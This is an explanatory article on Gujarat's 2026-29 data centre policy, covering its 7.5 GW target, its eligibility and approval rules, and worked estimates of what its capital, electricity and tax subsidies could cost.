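# Gujarat's data centre policy for 2026-29 and its 7.5 GW target

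## What Gujarat announced and how the policy came about

Gujarat is a state of about 70 million people on India's west coast. In the summer of 2026, its government offered long-term subsidies to companies that build very large data centres there. A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. The largest now serve mostly cloud computing and artificial intelligence, and a single site can use as much electricity as a large city. The industry calls these projects hyperscale. They house very large cloud or AI operators and usually have capacities of tens or hundreds of megawatts, sometimes more.

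Gujarat's policy is called the Viksit Gujarat Data Centre Policy 2026-29. *Viksit* means "developed" and echoes the national government's slogan of a developed India by 2047. Indian Infrastructure's *Gujarat government launches Data Centre Policy 2026-29* gives the main figures. The state wants 7.5 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity, which is also the most it will subsidise, and each subsidised site must get at least 51% of the electricity for its core operations from green sources. The state expects ₹6 lakh crore of investment. A crore is 10 million and a lakh crore is one trillion, so this is 6 trillion rupees, which W.Media's *Gujarat data center policy expected to attract investments worth US$ 62.9 billion* (2026) converts to US$62.9 billion. The figure came from Manoj Kumar Das, the state's most senior civil servant, and is a forecast of what companies will spend, not a sum in the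 state's budget.

### Launch and notification

Chief Minister Bhupendra Patel, the head of the state government, launched the policy on 9 July 2026 at Mahatma Mandir, a convention centre in the state capital, Gandhinagar. The deputy chief minister, Harsh Sanghavi, and the science and technology minister, Arjun Modhwadia, whose department drafted the policy, also attended, according to *Gujarat Unveils Data Centre Policy 2026-29, Eyes ₹6 Lakh Crore Investment* (Thomas, 2026). Both have spoken for the policy since.

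Patel tied the policy to India's national budget for 2026-27. *Gujarat will become country's best destination for data centres, says CM Patel* (IANS, 2026) reports that he spoke in a speech of a 20-year tax holiday for global data centre operations. The tax break is narrower than he described. According to PIB, the central government's press office, it runs until 2047 and covers only eligible foreign cloud providers that use data centres in India for their global business. Their sales within India must go through an Indian reseller, under the existing tax rules. The holiday therefore helps the foreign companies that use the data centres, while Gujarat's subsidies go to whoever builds and runs them. This gives a state that wants those foreign customers a reason to add its own offer to the national one.

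Four weeks later, on 7 August, the state officially published ("notified") the policy as a government resolution. ANI's *Gujarat Unveils Green AI Data Centre Policy, Targets 7.5 GW Capacity* (2026) and an IANS report both covered this the same day, with the same figures.

It is unclear when the policy's three years began. India Briefing's *Gujarat Data Center Policy 2026-29* gives 9 July as the start date. *Gujarat's Bets on Data Center Opportunity*, from the law firm DSK Legal, counts the three years from notification, which would mean 7 August. The later date fits the department's usual practice better. The four-week difference could decide a late application in mid-2029, because a company has to win its first formal approval before the policy ends.

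### A resolution, not a law

Gujarat issued its data centre policy through a government resolution, which is a written order of the state's executive. A law would have required the Assembly to pass a bill and the Governor to assent to it. India's constitution extends a state's executive power to the subjects on which its legislature can make laws, and state governments routinely use that power to create subsidy schemes without a bill. The resolution was five weeks old when Modhwadia answered a question about the policy in the Assembly on 11 September, an exchange recorded in IANS's *In Gujarat Assembly, Minister says state aims to become AI-era prime mover* (2026).

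The same department issued a similar resolution in February 2025, and its full text is a good guide to how these resolutions are written. Government of Gujarat's *Gujarat Global Capability Center (GCC) Policy (2025-30)* (2025) subsidises the engineering and back-office centres that multinational companies run in the state. It takes effect from the date of notification. The department's principal secretary signed it in the name of the Governor, with the Finance Department's agreement, and it identifies the budget line that pays for the subsidies. It gives the department final authority to interpret its clauses and keeps the government's right to "review and amend various aspects of the Policy from time to time". The data centre resolution very probably contains similar clauses, and Dasgupta and colleagues report that a new policy can supersede it before its three years are up.

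This matters to investors because some of the subsidies run for 20 years. The Assembly votes on the state's budget one year at a time, so each year's payments need a new grant. A later government can also change the terms, or cut the scheme back, by issuing another resolution. Neighbouring Maharashtra changed its own scheme this way in June 2026, in the industry's favour. Its October 2024 resolution had allowed three "green" data centre parks, planned at first for Mumbai and Navi Mumbai, according to the International Bar Association's *Green data centres in India*. Power Peak Digest's *Maharashtra expands green data center park policy statewide* reports that a cabinet sub-committee approved changes in April, and that a new resolution raised the number of parks to twenty and opened the scheme to the whole state.

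Companies do have some protection. In 1979, India's Supreme Court held Uttar Pradesh to a sales-tax exemption it had promised Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills, because the company had relied on the promise when it built its factory. Later judgments allow a government to go back on such a promise when an overriding public interest requires it. A company with an approved project in Gujarat would therefore have an argument to make in court, though a weaker one than if a statute entitled it to the benefits.

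A resolution also cannot override existing law or give orders to an independent regulator, which explains some cautious wording in the policy. A data centre may buy electricity from a supplier of its choice, but only as electricity regulations permit. If it wants a licence to distribute power itself, the state "may facilitate and support" its application to the Gujarat Electricity Regulatory Commission, which makes the decision.

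In February 2026 the state declared the running of data centres an essential service under the Gujarat Essential Services Maintenance Act, 1972, which allows it to prohibit strikes in such services. DeshGujarat's *Gujarat Govt notifies Data Centres as ‘Essential Service’* (2026) dates the official Gazette notice to 19 February. The new policy lists essential-service status among its benefits, but that status gets its legal force from the Act and the February notice.

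### Units, and why AI needs so much power

The industry measures data centres by electrical power. IT load is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads, and is given in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Estimating the electricity bill from the IT load also requires the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is all the electricity a data centre uses divided by what its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.3, for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses, the data centre uses another 0.3 for cooling, power conversion and other overheads. On Indian electricity bills, a "unit" is a kilowatt-hour.

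Take a project with 1 GW of IT load, of which the computers use 80% on average, at a PUE of 1.3. A year has 8,760 hours, so its annual consumption is

1 GW × 0.8 × 1.3 × 8,760 hours ≈ 9,110 GWh, or about 9.1 TWh.

That is 9.1 TWh (9.1 billion units) a year, a steady draw of slightly more than 1 GW. This 1 GW example assumes 80% use and a PUE of 1.3. The same site would need 6.8 TWh at 60% use, or 10.5 TWh at 80% use with a PUE of 1.5, which is conceivable in a hot climate.

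AI increases demand for both power and cooling. Developers train a large model on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. According to Outlook India, these run continuously for weeks or months. Answering users' requests after training also takes a lot of computing. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Because the chips in an AI system constantly exchange data, engineers pack them close together, which concentrates the heat. A rack (the cabinet that holds the machines) in an ordinary data centre might draw 5 to 10 kW. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 GPUs, draws roughly 120 kW. It is hard to remove that much heat from such a small space with air, so operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips.

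### How large 7.5 GW is

Modhwadia told the Assembly in September that India had 1.5 GW of data centres and the world 122 GW, so Gujarat alone was aiming for five times the national total. His figure for India is close to the one in Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update 2025* (2025), which counted 1.6 GW of live IT capacity in the country's seven main markets at the end of 2025. Mumbai had 767 MW of this, followed by Chennai (192 MW), the Delhi region (175 MW), Bengaluru (170 MW), Hyderabad (151 MW), Pune (145 MW) and Kolkata (23 MW). Gujarat's target is 4.6 times the Knight Frank total. In July, according to W.Media, Modhwadia had given a higher figure for India's capacity, 2 to 3 GW.

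None of the seven markets is in Gujarat. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) places about 90% of Indian capacity in Mumbai, Chennai, Bengaluru and the Delhi region. Knight Frank puts their share closer to 80%. Gujarat starts from a small base on either estimate.

Electricity use offers a rough check on the 122 GW figure. Knight Frank estimates that the world's data centres consumed 384 TWh in 2024, after growth of about 17% a year since 2020. That is an average draw of 44 GW, which would reach 60 GW after two more years at the same pace, or about half of the 122 GW. This is possible, since operators build ahead of demand and keep equipment in reserve, but it suggests that the minister's figure describes installed capacity rather than how much of it is in use. In the same speech, Modhwadia gave India's share as around 2%, but 1.5 GW out of 122 GW is 1.2%. A 2% share would need about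 2.4 GW, which is closer to the July estimate.

Indian operators brought 371.5 MW into service in 2025, by Knight Frank's count. At that rate, the whole country would need about 20 years to build 7.5 GW. The rate will surely rise because AI has changed the market, accounting for 78% of the capacity customers leased in 2025, up from 23% the year before. Developers had 8.3 GW in their long-term plans across the main markets, but only 322 MW was under construction.

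### The earlier incentives

Gujarat came late to this competition. Since February 2022 it had offered data centres money under its general policy for the information technology industry, the Gujarat IT/ITeS Policy 2022-27. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat struggles to attract data centres as other states surge ahead*, published before the new policy, complained that Uttar Pradesh, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu and Maharashtra had special policies for data centres, but it overstated the contrast by claiming that Gujarat had no provisions at all.

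Gujarat's IT/ITeS policy for 2022–27 originally paid up to ₹150 crore towards the capital cost of a new data centre and ₹1 per unit of electricity, according to Careers360's *Gujarat govt launches new IT policy*. The electricity subsidy lasted five years from the start of commercial operation or the state's first approval, whichever came later, according to the Government of Gujarat's *Implementation Guidelines for Gujarat IT / ITeS Policy (2022–27)* (2022). The state revised the data centre clause in October 2024 and invited companies to express interest under the new terms in July 2025. Under the Government of Gujarat's *Expression of Interest (EOI) for Inviting Companies for Setting-up Data Center* (2025), the state offered 30% of eligible capital spending, up to ₹50 crore, or ₹200 crore for units in the higher category, and 15% of eligible running costs, up to ₹40 crore. It also offered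 help with loan interest and a full refund of electricity duty.

To qualify, a data centre needed at least 4,000 square feet of floor space and either 150 racks, 900 kW of IT power or 200,000 processor cores. A centre with 150 racks and 900 kW would average 6 kW per rack, which is typical of conventional computing. Eight of Nvidia's AI racks would be enough to reach 900 kW.

The ceilings were what made the policy unsuitable for hyperscale projects. In February 2026, with those terms still in place, the state signed a preliminary agreement with L&T Vyoma, part of the engineering group Larsen & Toubro, for a 250 MW campus at Dholera, a planned industrial city south-west of Ahmedabad. DeshGujarat's *Gujarat govt inks MoU with L&T Vyoma for Hyperscale AI Data Centre* (2026) gives the estimated investment as ₹25,000 crore, or ₹100 crore per megawatt. A 30% subsidy hits the ₹200 crore ceiling once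 eligible spending reaches ₹667 crore, and at L&T Vyoma's prices that buys less than 7 MW. On the whole campus the maximum grant would have covered 0.8% of the cost. The help with running costs was just as thin. A 250 MW site, a quarter of the 1 GW example, uses about 2.3 billion units a year, and ₹40 crore comes to less than a fifth of a rupee on each. The dates did not fit either: L&T Vyoma proposed to begin development in 2028, and the policy was due to end in 2027. (L&T Vyoma's prices would also put the full 7.5 GW at ₹7.5 lakh crore, a quarter more than the state's forecast.)

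Before the policy was announced, Vibes of India's *Dholera Eyes Rs 4 Lakh Crore Data Centre Boom* reported that the state had reserved land for a data centre park, was drafting a dedicated policy and was ready to tailor incentives to individual investors. The policy was part of a wider round of subsidies. Shortly before it, the state had announced a Viksit Gujarat Industrial Policy with its 2027 investment summit in mind, according to The Secretariat's *Gujarat Unveils New Industrial Policy, Targets ₹10 Lakh Crore Investments*.

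Patel called the data centre policy the first of its kind. It is Gujarat's first policy devoted to data centres alone, but other states had such policies earlier. Uttar Pradesh's was already drawing data centres to the Delhi region, and CSIS's *Haryana approves the Haryana Data Center Policy 2026* (2026) records another, approved in May 2026. The biggest change in Gujarat was to the minimum project size eligible for state support. The new policy, which replaces the data centre incentives of 2022-27, sets the minimum at 150 MW of IT load, more than 160 times the old threshold of 900 kW. A company that wants to build a 20 MW data centre in Gujarat appears to have lost the modest support it could have claimed before.

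## Who qualifies, how approval works and what 7.5 GW means

The new minimum of 150 MW is more than Pune's live capacity. A site of that size would use about 1.4 TWh of electricity a year, on the same assumptions as the 1 GW example. It would cost ₹15,000 crore, or about US$1.6 billion, at L&T Vyoma's ₹100 crore per megawatt.

Modhwadia told the Assembly in September that data centres generally range from 50-100 MW up to 2 GW, IANS reported, so the policy's minimum size excludes the lower end of the minister's range. The minimum also means the state will deal with only a few companies, since fifty projects of the smallest permitted size would use up the 7.5 GW. Companies had proposed 19 projects by September, averaging about 0.9 GW each, and about eight of that size would reach the target.

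### Which projects and companies count

The threshold applies to what Dasgupta and colleagues call "approved installed IT load capacity", not to the size of a company's grid connection. At a PUE of 1.3, a site that draws 150 MW at full load has only about 115 MW for its computers, so it would need to draw about 195 MW to qualify.

The word "approved" means that the test applies to the plan the state accepts. Developers rarely open a large campus all at once. L&T Vyoma, for example, intends to build its 250 MW at Dholera in phases. Neither Dasgupta and colleagues nor India Briefing mentions a date by which the full 150 MW must be running, or a penalty for stopping at 100 MW. If the policy has no such rule, a company could win approval for a large campus and then build a smaller one.

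Companies, special purpose vehicles (companies set up to own a single project) and other legal entities can apply, whether they develop or operate data centres, according to India Briefing. Dasgupta and colleagues write that any combination of joint ventures, subsidiaries, affiliates, developers, operators and "user" entities can also pool their investment, which the High Powered Committee, the state committee that considers investments under the policy, then looks at as a whole.

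Pooling suits an industry in which different companies pay for different parts of a data centre. In a colocation data centre, one company owns the building, power equipment and cooling, and rents space to customers who bring their own machines. A cloud company may lease a whole building and install its own network equipment. If the state counted only the landlord's spending, the customer's spending would be left out of the eligible investment, which sets the ceiling on the subsidies. Partners still have to agree on who receives the money and who repays it if the project falls short. The policy also lets a data centre sub-lease its land or floor space without extra charge "at first instance", which presumably means that only the first sub-lease is free.

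A project that already receives incentives under another Gujarat scheme cannot claim under this one, but India Briefing reports that projects can combine the policy with central government support. A company therefore has to choose between the data centre policy and, for example, the state's new industrial policy, but its foreign customers can still use the national tax holiday. L&T Vyoma appears free to apply, because India Briefing describes the bar as covering projects already receiving state incentives, and the company had only a preliminary agreement with the state in February.

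### From the portal to the first payment

Companies start an application on the policy's website. IANS reported on the day of notification that the state had posted the eligibility rules, the incentives and the procedure for a "Pre-Expression of Interest" there. In this preliminary step, a company tells the state what it would like to build, without binding either side. The totals that ministers quote for investor interest consist largely of such statements.

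The project then goes to the High Powered Committee. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the committee and the state government consider investments "as applicable", but do not specify which projects also need a decision from ministers. If the project is cleared, the company receives in-principle approval, which is the state's first formal acceptance of the project. This approval fixes the IT load and starts several of the subsidy periods.

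The company then builds at its own expense. The best guide to the later steps is the procedure the same department used under the previous policy. The Government of Gujarat's *Implementation Guidelines IT ITeS Policy 2022 27* set out five stages: application, in-principle approval, submission of claims, final approval and payment. Companies had to use an online incentive portal. If the department keeps this sequence, in-principle approval gives a company the right to submit claims, and the state decides what it owes only after checking them. A developer and its bank would then have to finance construction expecting subsidies to arrive years later.

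Sources disagree about when a project must have been approved to qualify. Dasgupta and colleagues write that only projects that received in-principle approval "3 years before the current policy" are eligible, while India Briefing writes that a company must obtain its approval within the policy period, 2026 to 2029. India Briefing is almost certainly right. Read literally, the other version would limit a scheme for new hyperscale campuses to projects that the state had approved by 2023, when its incentives were too small to attract such campuses. It would also make the call for new applicants pointless. Dasgupta and colleagues also count the subsidy periods from in-principle approval "under this Policy", which excludes earlier approvals. The most likely explanation is that they misstated a clause requiring approval within the policy's three years.

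A company with an older agreement must therefore apply again, and it has a reason to wait for a decision before it starts building. Investment counts for subsidies if made within the eligible investment period, which begins on the date of in-principle approval, so money spent earlier seems not to count. The previous policy was less strict because a new data centre could claim capital costs from its first investment bill, as long as the bill was no older than the policy. For a project of ₹15,000 crore or more, a few months of early construction could put a large sum outside the subsidy calculation. If the committee is slow to decide, it would delay projects that the state is trying to attract.

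### The timetable

The three-year period for approvals almost certainly runs from the policy's notification on 7 August 2026, not from its launch. India Briefing gives a 9 July date, but published it before the state had notified the policy. The last approvals would then come in early August 2029, unless the High Powered Committee extends the policy.

Approval starts a second, longer period of eight years for the company to make its eligible investment, which the state can extend by up to two years. Other periods begin only when the data centre starts commercial operations. The table applies the periods that Dasgupta and colleagues list to two imaginary projects, one early and one late.

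| Period | Counted from | Length | Approved January 2027, opens January 2030 | Approved July 2029, opens July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment that counts for subsidies | In-principle approval | 8 years, plus up to 2 | Ends January 2035, or 2037 if extended | Ends July 2037, or 2039 if extended |
| SGST refund on equipment and buildings | In-principle approval | 8 years | Ends January 2035 | Ends July 2037 |
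| Claims for the Dholera capital subsidy | In-principle approval | 10 years | Ends January 2037 | Ends July 2039 |
| Electricity subsidies and SGST refund on services | Start of commercial operations | 20 years | Ends January 2050 | Ends July 2053 |

A project approved in the policy's last weeks could therefore still be under construction in 2037, or in 2039 with the extension. If it opened then, the state would subsidise its electricity until the late 2050s.

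Dasgupta and colleagues mention extra time only for the investment period, so the extension may be worth less than it appears. Unless the resolution also extends the SGST refund, a company that buys equipment in its ninth year would get no refund on it, even though the purchase still counts as eligible investment. Using the extension also leaves less time to claim the capital subsidy, which is offered only at Dholera. A company that finishes investing in eight years has two more years to claim, while one that takes all ten must submit its last claim by the day its investment period ends.

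Phased construction complicates the 20-year periods too. The summary by Dasgupta and colleagues refers to a single start date for commercial operations, but a campus may open one building in 2030 and its last in 2036. If the 20 years start for the whole site when the first building opens, the last building gets 14 years of electricity subsidy. The state would pay for longer if each building had its own 20-year period. On a 1 GW campus, the difference would be billions of subsidised units of electricity.

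### "7.5 GW by 2029"

Some accounts treat the policy's end date as a construction deadline. Policy Mandala, an Indian series of policy explainers, says the state aims to create 7.5 GW of capacity by 2029. IANS put the same date in the headline of its report on the resolution, though the report itself gives none.

Dasgupta and colleagues describe 7.5 GW as the total capacity up to which the incentives are available. Indian Infrastructure also connects the figure to the projects the policy covers and sets no date for it. The timetable contradicts the idea that the state wants 7.5 GW in operation by August 2029, because companies have until 2037 to invest. Under the known terms, the state will stop granting new approvals in 2029, but no set capacity has to be running by then and there are no interim milestones. The policy provides for an annual review but, according to Policy Mandala, defines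 no indicators for it. Policy Mandala suggests that the state track working capacity and investment actually made.

The pace of construction in India also rules out the literal reading. *Data Centres*, by the Indian credit-rating agency ICRA, forecasts that the whole country's capacity will grow from 1,250 MW in the financial year 2025 to between 2,400 and 2,500 MW in 2028, or about 400 MW a year. Gujarat, which has very little capacity now, would have to add 2.5 GW a year, six times as much, to reach 7.5 GW in three years. ICRA's forecast may be too cautious, since it puts developers' plans at 3.0-3.5 GW over seven to ten years, less than half of the 8.3 GW that Knight Frank counted. But L&T Vyoma, one of the first companies to come forward, proposes to begin development only in 2028. By August 2029 Gujarat could reasonably have approvals for most or all of the 7.5 GW and the first buildings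 of a few campuses.

Even if the 7.5 GW is spread over the ten years from 2027 to 2037, Gujarat would have to add an average of 750 MW a year, nearly twice the pace ICRA expects for the whole country.

The effect of the limit also depends on whether the state counts capacity when it is installed or when it is approved. India Briefing writes that incentives will be available until Gujarat achieves 7.5 GW of installed capacity. On that reading, the state could approve 12 GW, for example, and support whatever companies built first. A developer might then win approval, spend several years on construction and find the quota already full, so banks would be reluctant to lend. Installed capacity might also include data centres that never asked for a subsidy, such as those below 150 MW, which would leave less of the quota for others. If the state instead counts capacity at approval, every approved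 developer has a secure place, but a stalled project can hold on to its share for eight years or more while others wait.

Modhwadia's remarks point to the second method. The minister told the Assembly that the government initially intended to approve 7.5 GW of projects in a single phase and to base later decisions on requirements and available capacity.

### Choosing among the applicants

By early November, companies had submitted 27 proposals for about 24 GW, more than three times the 7.5 GW limit, according to Akila News' *Gujarat Receives 27 Data Centre Proposals Worth ₹23 Lakh Crore* (2026), which cites the Times of India.

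Approval in a single phase could mean that the committee will compare all the proposals and pick the best 7.5 GW, or only that the state will not divide the quota by year. Either way, approved projects may fill the quota long before August 2029. A company applying in 2028 would then need an approved project to drop out, the state to raise the limit, or a later policy to take over. The High Powered Committee can extend the policy's duration, but it is uncertain whether it can also raise the 7.5 GW limit. The government might have to issue an amended resolution to do that.

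Officials have left some room to go beyond 7.5 GW. On launch day, *Gujarat Data Centre Policy 2026-29* (2026), an IANS report, described 7.5 GW as an "initial" capacity. A day later, *Data Centres Exempted from Stamp Duty* (Sagathiya, 2026), in the newspaper Gujarat Samachar, reported that the state had received proposals for 10 GW and planned to develop up to 8 GW of them. The extra 0.5 GW may just be rounding. The same article put demand in Dholera alone at twice the policy's capacity, or 15 GW. That is inconsistent with 10 GW of proposals across the state unless the two figures measure different things, such as formal proposals and early enquiries.

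Modhwadia gave the Assembly no selection criteria, and neither Dasgupta and colleagues nor India Briefing describes a points system or an order of priority. The simplest method, first come, first served, would be quick and hard to manipulate, but it would reward companies for filing early rather than for having land, customers and finance in place. A state could instead rank projects by their readiness, their share of green electricity or how little subsidy they ask for. Ranking takes longer, and without published criteria the losing companies would have grounds to suspect favouritism.

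Cutting every proposal by the same proportion would work badly because of the 150 MW minimum. To fit 24 GW into 7.5 GW, the state would have to reduce each proposal to about 31% of its size, and any project below 480 MW would fall under the minimum. L&T Vyoma's 250 MW proposal would shrink to 78 MW. The method would also favour applicants who had exaggerated their plans, which they can do without penalty while their statements are non-binding.

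Developers generally announce more data centres than they build, partly because they approach several states at once and then settle on one. If the state approves exactly 7.5 GW and a third of it is never built, Gujarat will end up with 5 GW. If approvals lapsed when developers missed a deadline for buying land or signing a power contract, the state could give the capacity to the next company in line. The published summaries mention no such deadline.

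### Building rules and permits

Approved projects also get help that costs the state little or no money. Much of it relaxes building rules written with offices, factories and housing in mind.

Floor space index (FSI) is a building's total floor area divided by the area of its plot. The policy allows data centres additional FSI, within local development rules, and lets buildings cover up to 70% of the plot. If the local FSI were 2, a developer could fit the 200,000 square metres of floor space allowed on a 10-hectare site into three storeys, rather than the five needed with 40% coverage. Lower buildings suit data centres because racks full of AI chips and their cooling pipes are very heavy. India Briefing adds that the rules on floor heights are flexible, which leaves space for cables and cooling equipment above and below the machines.

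Parking requirements fall sharply because few people work in a data centre. Dasgupta and colleagues report a rule of one car space per 1,000 square metres of office area, so the computer halls do not count. If 5,000 of those 200,000 square metres were offices, the developer would need to provide five spaces.

Operators can put chillers, which cool the fluid in the cooling system, on the roof if the structure is strong enough and the Airports Authority of India agrees. They can stack diesel generators and transformers on each floor or on the roof if the fire department has no objection. Both permissions free up ground otherwise needed for equipment yards. For security, the boundary wall can be up to 3.6 metres high. Fire and safety norms still determine the width of internal roads.

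These concessions are more useful in built-up areas, where land is scarce, than on the plains of Dholera. In Dholera they probably mainly save time, since a developer does not have to seek an exemption for each departure from the ordinary rules. The state also promises to speed up permits. Sagathiya reports that companies will get project approval through a single-window system, in which one office handles applications that would otherwise go to several departments. Indian Infrastructure describes a dedicated mechanism for helping investors with statutory approvals. A single window makes the process faster, but projects must still meet the same requirements, and a state office cannot grant approvals that belong to a central body such as the Airports Authority. The state also offers to support applications for power connections and water, and to arrange supplies.

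### Essential-service status and strikes

The building concessions come with the policy, but the February notification already gives essential-service status to data centres of any size throughout Gujarat. DeshGujarat reports that the status covers their operation, management, maintenance and support. The department reasoned that a disruption would cause the public "grave hardship" because data centres host government services, financial systems, healthcare platforms and communication networks. Hospitals, sanitation, water, electricity and transport have the same status.

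The notification by itself probably does not make a strike illegal. Such laws in India usually work in two steps. The government first declares a service essential, as Gujarat has done. If a strike looks likely, it can then issue a separate order that bans strikes there for a limited time. Under the central government's Essential Services Maintenance Act of 1968, such an order lasts six months, and the government can extend it by up to six more. Anyone who takes part in a banned strike risks a fine or up to six months in prison. Gujarat's 1972 Act came only four years later and very likely follows the same pattern, though its periods and penalties may differ.

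This means the state can step in quickly if a dispute threatens to shut down an operator's site. Technicians, and probably the contractors who maintain the cooling and power systems, could lose their strongest means of bargaining. The notification does not list construction, so the much larger workforce that builds a data centre appears to fall outside it. Developers would still have to deal with strikes by builders themselves, and any delay would use up part of the eight years in which investment counts for subsidies.

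## How the subsidies are calculated and what they could cost

Gujarat's earlier incentives covered a much larger share of a data centre's construction cost, but with a low cap. Under the new policy, most of the subsidy depends on how much electricity a data centre uses. The capital subsidy has fallen to 2.5% and is available only at Dholera, but the state will pay ₹1 per unit of electricity for 20 years and refund the electricity duty.

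Official announcements list the types of subsidy but not the amounts, and IANS's *Gujarat notifies data centre policy to build 7.5 GW green AI capacity* (2026) lists seven types without rates. One of these, support for desalination plants, is too small to affect the totals. Dasgupta and colleagues give the fullest account of the rates and limits.

### Eligible investment

The capital subsidy and the cap on the total a project can receive are both percentages of eligible fixed capital investment (EFCI), the part of a project's capital cost that the state counts. According to India Briefing, EFCI includes buildings, electrical and mechanical systems, cooling, networking, backup power and security, but excludes land, land development and semiconductor chips.

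The chip exclusion is hard to apply because operators buy chips already installed in servers or complete racks. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, for example, includes power supplies, cabling and liquid cooling. The state could exclude the price of the whole rack or only the price of its chips, and on a large campus the difference could be thousands of crores of rupees.

Total eligible investment is also capped at 80% of the project's fixed capital investment or ₹60,000 crore, whichever is lower. The two limits are equal for a project that costs ₹75,000 crore, and spending more than that does not raise the maximum. The state's forecast of ₹6 lakh crore for 7.5 GW works out at ₹80 crore per megawatt, so a campus of about 940 MW would reach the ₹60,000 crore limit. The 27 company proposals that Akila News reported in November come to ₹23 lakh crore for about 24 GW, or ₹96 crore per megawatt, which lowers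 the threshold to about 780 MW. These proposals average about 900 MW, so many applicants would be at or near the limit.

This limit applies to each "approved data center entity", so a developer planning 2 GW has a reason to split the project between two companies with 1 GW each. The High Powered Committee considers the investments of partners and affiliates jointly, so it may be able to refuse such a split, but the published summaries do not make this clear.

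### Capital, interest and land

At Dholera, the state pays 2.5% of eligible investment, up to ₹1,500 crore per project. Sagathiya describes 2.5% capital assistance "for 10 years", which could mean 2.5% every year, or 25% in all. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a single 2.5% that the company can claim over up to ten years. Vision IAS's *Explained* (2026), a summary of an Indian Express article, gives the same reading, which is almost certainly correct.

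Batteries can account for at most 10% of the capital subsidy a project claims. For a project that receives the full ₹1,500 crore, that is ₹150 crore, or 2.5% of ₹6,000 crore spent on batteries. Any battery spending above ₹6,000 crore would get no capital subsidy. The limit probably exists because batteries could otherwise take up much of the money meant for data centres. It matters only in Dholera, because projects elsewhere get no capital subsidy.

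The state will subsidise interest on term loans for fixed capital investment by up to 4 percentage points a year for ten years. It caps the subsidy at ₹25 crore a year, or ₹250 crore per project over the ten years, so only loans of up to ₹625 crore can receive the full 4 points. The cap makes the subsidy small relative to a large project's debt. If a 1 GW project costs ₹80,000 crore and the developer borrows 70% of it, ₹25 crore a year lowers the interest rate on the ₹56,000 crore debt by less than 0.05 percentage points. A 150 MW project with the same cost per megawatt and share of debt would save about 0.3 points.

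Sources differ on where the interest subsidy applies. Vision IAS lists it under the special terms for Dholera. Dasgupta and colleagues mention no such restriction, and Indian Infrastructure mentions Dholera only in connection with the capital subsidy. According to IANS, the extra 2.5% was the only benefit specific to Dholera that the minister, Modhwadia, named in the Assembly in September. The interest subsidy is therefore very probably available throughout the state. Either way, ₹25 crore a year would hardly influence the choice of site.

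Companies also pay no stamp duty or registration fee when they buy or lease land. Gujarat normally charges 4.9% and 1% on a sale, so a developer that bought land for ₹500 crore would save about ₹30 crore. The saving is small for a hyperscale project, but it is immediate, while the larger subsidies are refunds that may take years to arrive.

### Electricity

The tariff subsidy is ₹1 per unit for 20 years from the start of commercial operations. The 1 GW example uses about 9.11 billion units a year, so it would earn

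9.11 billion units × ₹1 = ₹9.11 billion, or ₹911 crore a year.

Over 20 years this comes to about ₹18,200 crore, twelve times the largest possible capital subsidy. This estimate assumes that the computers use 80% of their capacity on average. At 60%, the annual subsidy would fall to ₹683 crore.

A less efficient site would also receive more subsidy. At a PUE of 1.5 instead of 1.3, the state would pay about ₹140 crore more a year, for electricity used in cooling and other overheads. Operators would still lose money by wasting power, because a unit costs several times more than the ₹1 subsidy, but they would save less by using power efficiently. The state could avoid this by subsidising only the electricity that reaches the computers, or by setting a maximum PUE, but no summary of the policy mentions either rule.

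The cost also depends on which electricity the subsidy covers. Vision IAS describes it as ₹1 per unit of power consumed, which suggests that it covers all the electricity a data centre uses. The name "power tariff subsidy" could instead mean that it covers only electricity bought from the local utility at the regulated tariff. Under that narrower reading, a company that bought 51% of its power through open access would receive ₹446 crore a year in the 1 GW example, about half as much. The broader reading fits better with a policy that explicitly allows open access.

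For those who do use open access, the ₹1 subsidy roughly offsets one of the charges they face, a surcharge meant partly to compensate utilities for power they have contracted to buy and no longer need. According to CSIS's *Gujarat reduces the additional surcharge for Open Access Consumers* (2026), the regulator cut this surcharge from ₹1 to ₹0.76 a unit for April to September 2026. The surcharge changes every few months, while the subsidy appears to stay at ₹1 for two decades. At 4% annual inflation, a rupee paid in the twentieth year would buy what 46 paise buys today.

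The other large benefit is a full refund of electricity duty, also for 20 years. The duty is a state tax on electricity consumption under the *Gujarat Electricity Duty Act, 1958* (India Code). The Gujarat Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Tariff Schedule of Four State Owned DISCOMs* (2026) specifies that consumers pay it on top of the regulated price. The rate depends on the type of consumer. Large industrial users have long paid 15% of their bill, and commercial users more. The *Gujarat Electricity Duty (Amendment) Act, 2013* (Court Kutchehry) rewrote the legal definition of an "industrial undertaking", which depends on what a business predominantly does, so a data centre's rate depends on how the state classifies it.

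If the duty is 15% and electricity costs ₹6 a unit, the duty comes to ₹0.90 a unit, or ₹820 crore a year and ₹16,400 crore over 20 years in the 1 GW example. As a rough check, the state expects ₹13,022 crore from taxes and duties on electricity in 2026-27, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Gujarat Budget Analysis 2026-27*, and Gujarat uses roughly 150 billion units a year, which averages about ₹0.87 a unit. The match is partly luck, because some consumers pay much less than others, but the assumed duty is at least about the right size.

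Because the duty is a percentage, the refund rises with the price of power. If the price rose by 3% a year, the refund would pass ₹1 a unit within four years and be worth more than the tariff subsidy from then on. The state refunds only duty that a company has paid, so it owes nothing on exempt electricity.

### Refunds of state GST

Under the policy, Gujarat promises to refund all the state goods and services tax (SGST) on plant, machinery and buildings for eight years after in-principle approval. When buyer and seller are in the same state, half of India's goods and services tax (GST) goes to the state as SGST and half to the central government. A developer that buys cooling equipment for ₹100 crore from a supplier in Gujarat pays ₹18 crore of GST at the common 18% rate, and ₹9 crore of that is SGST.

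Akila News reports that to receive the refund, the company must permanently reverse, or give up, its input tax credit. This credit normally lets a business subtract the GST it has paid on purchases from the GST it collects from customers. Without the condition, the developer could recover the same ₹9 crore twice, first as a deduction from its tax bill and then as a refund.

For much of its equipment, a data centre with paying customers in India may prefer the credit to the refund. It can use the credit as soon as it has GST to pay, while the refund may take many years. The refund would be even less attractive if the state also required the company to reverse the central half of the credit, since the company would then give up ₹18 crore to get ₹9 crore back. The refund is most valuable where there is no credit to lose. Indian law generally denies credit for the construction of buildings, so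 developers have good reason to claim the refund on that spending.

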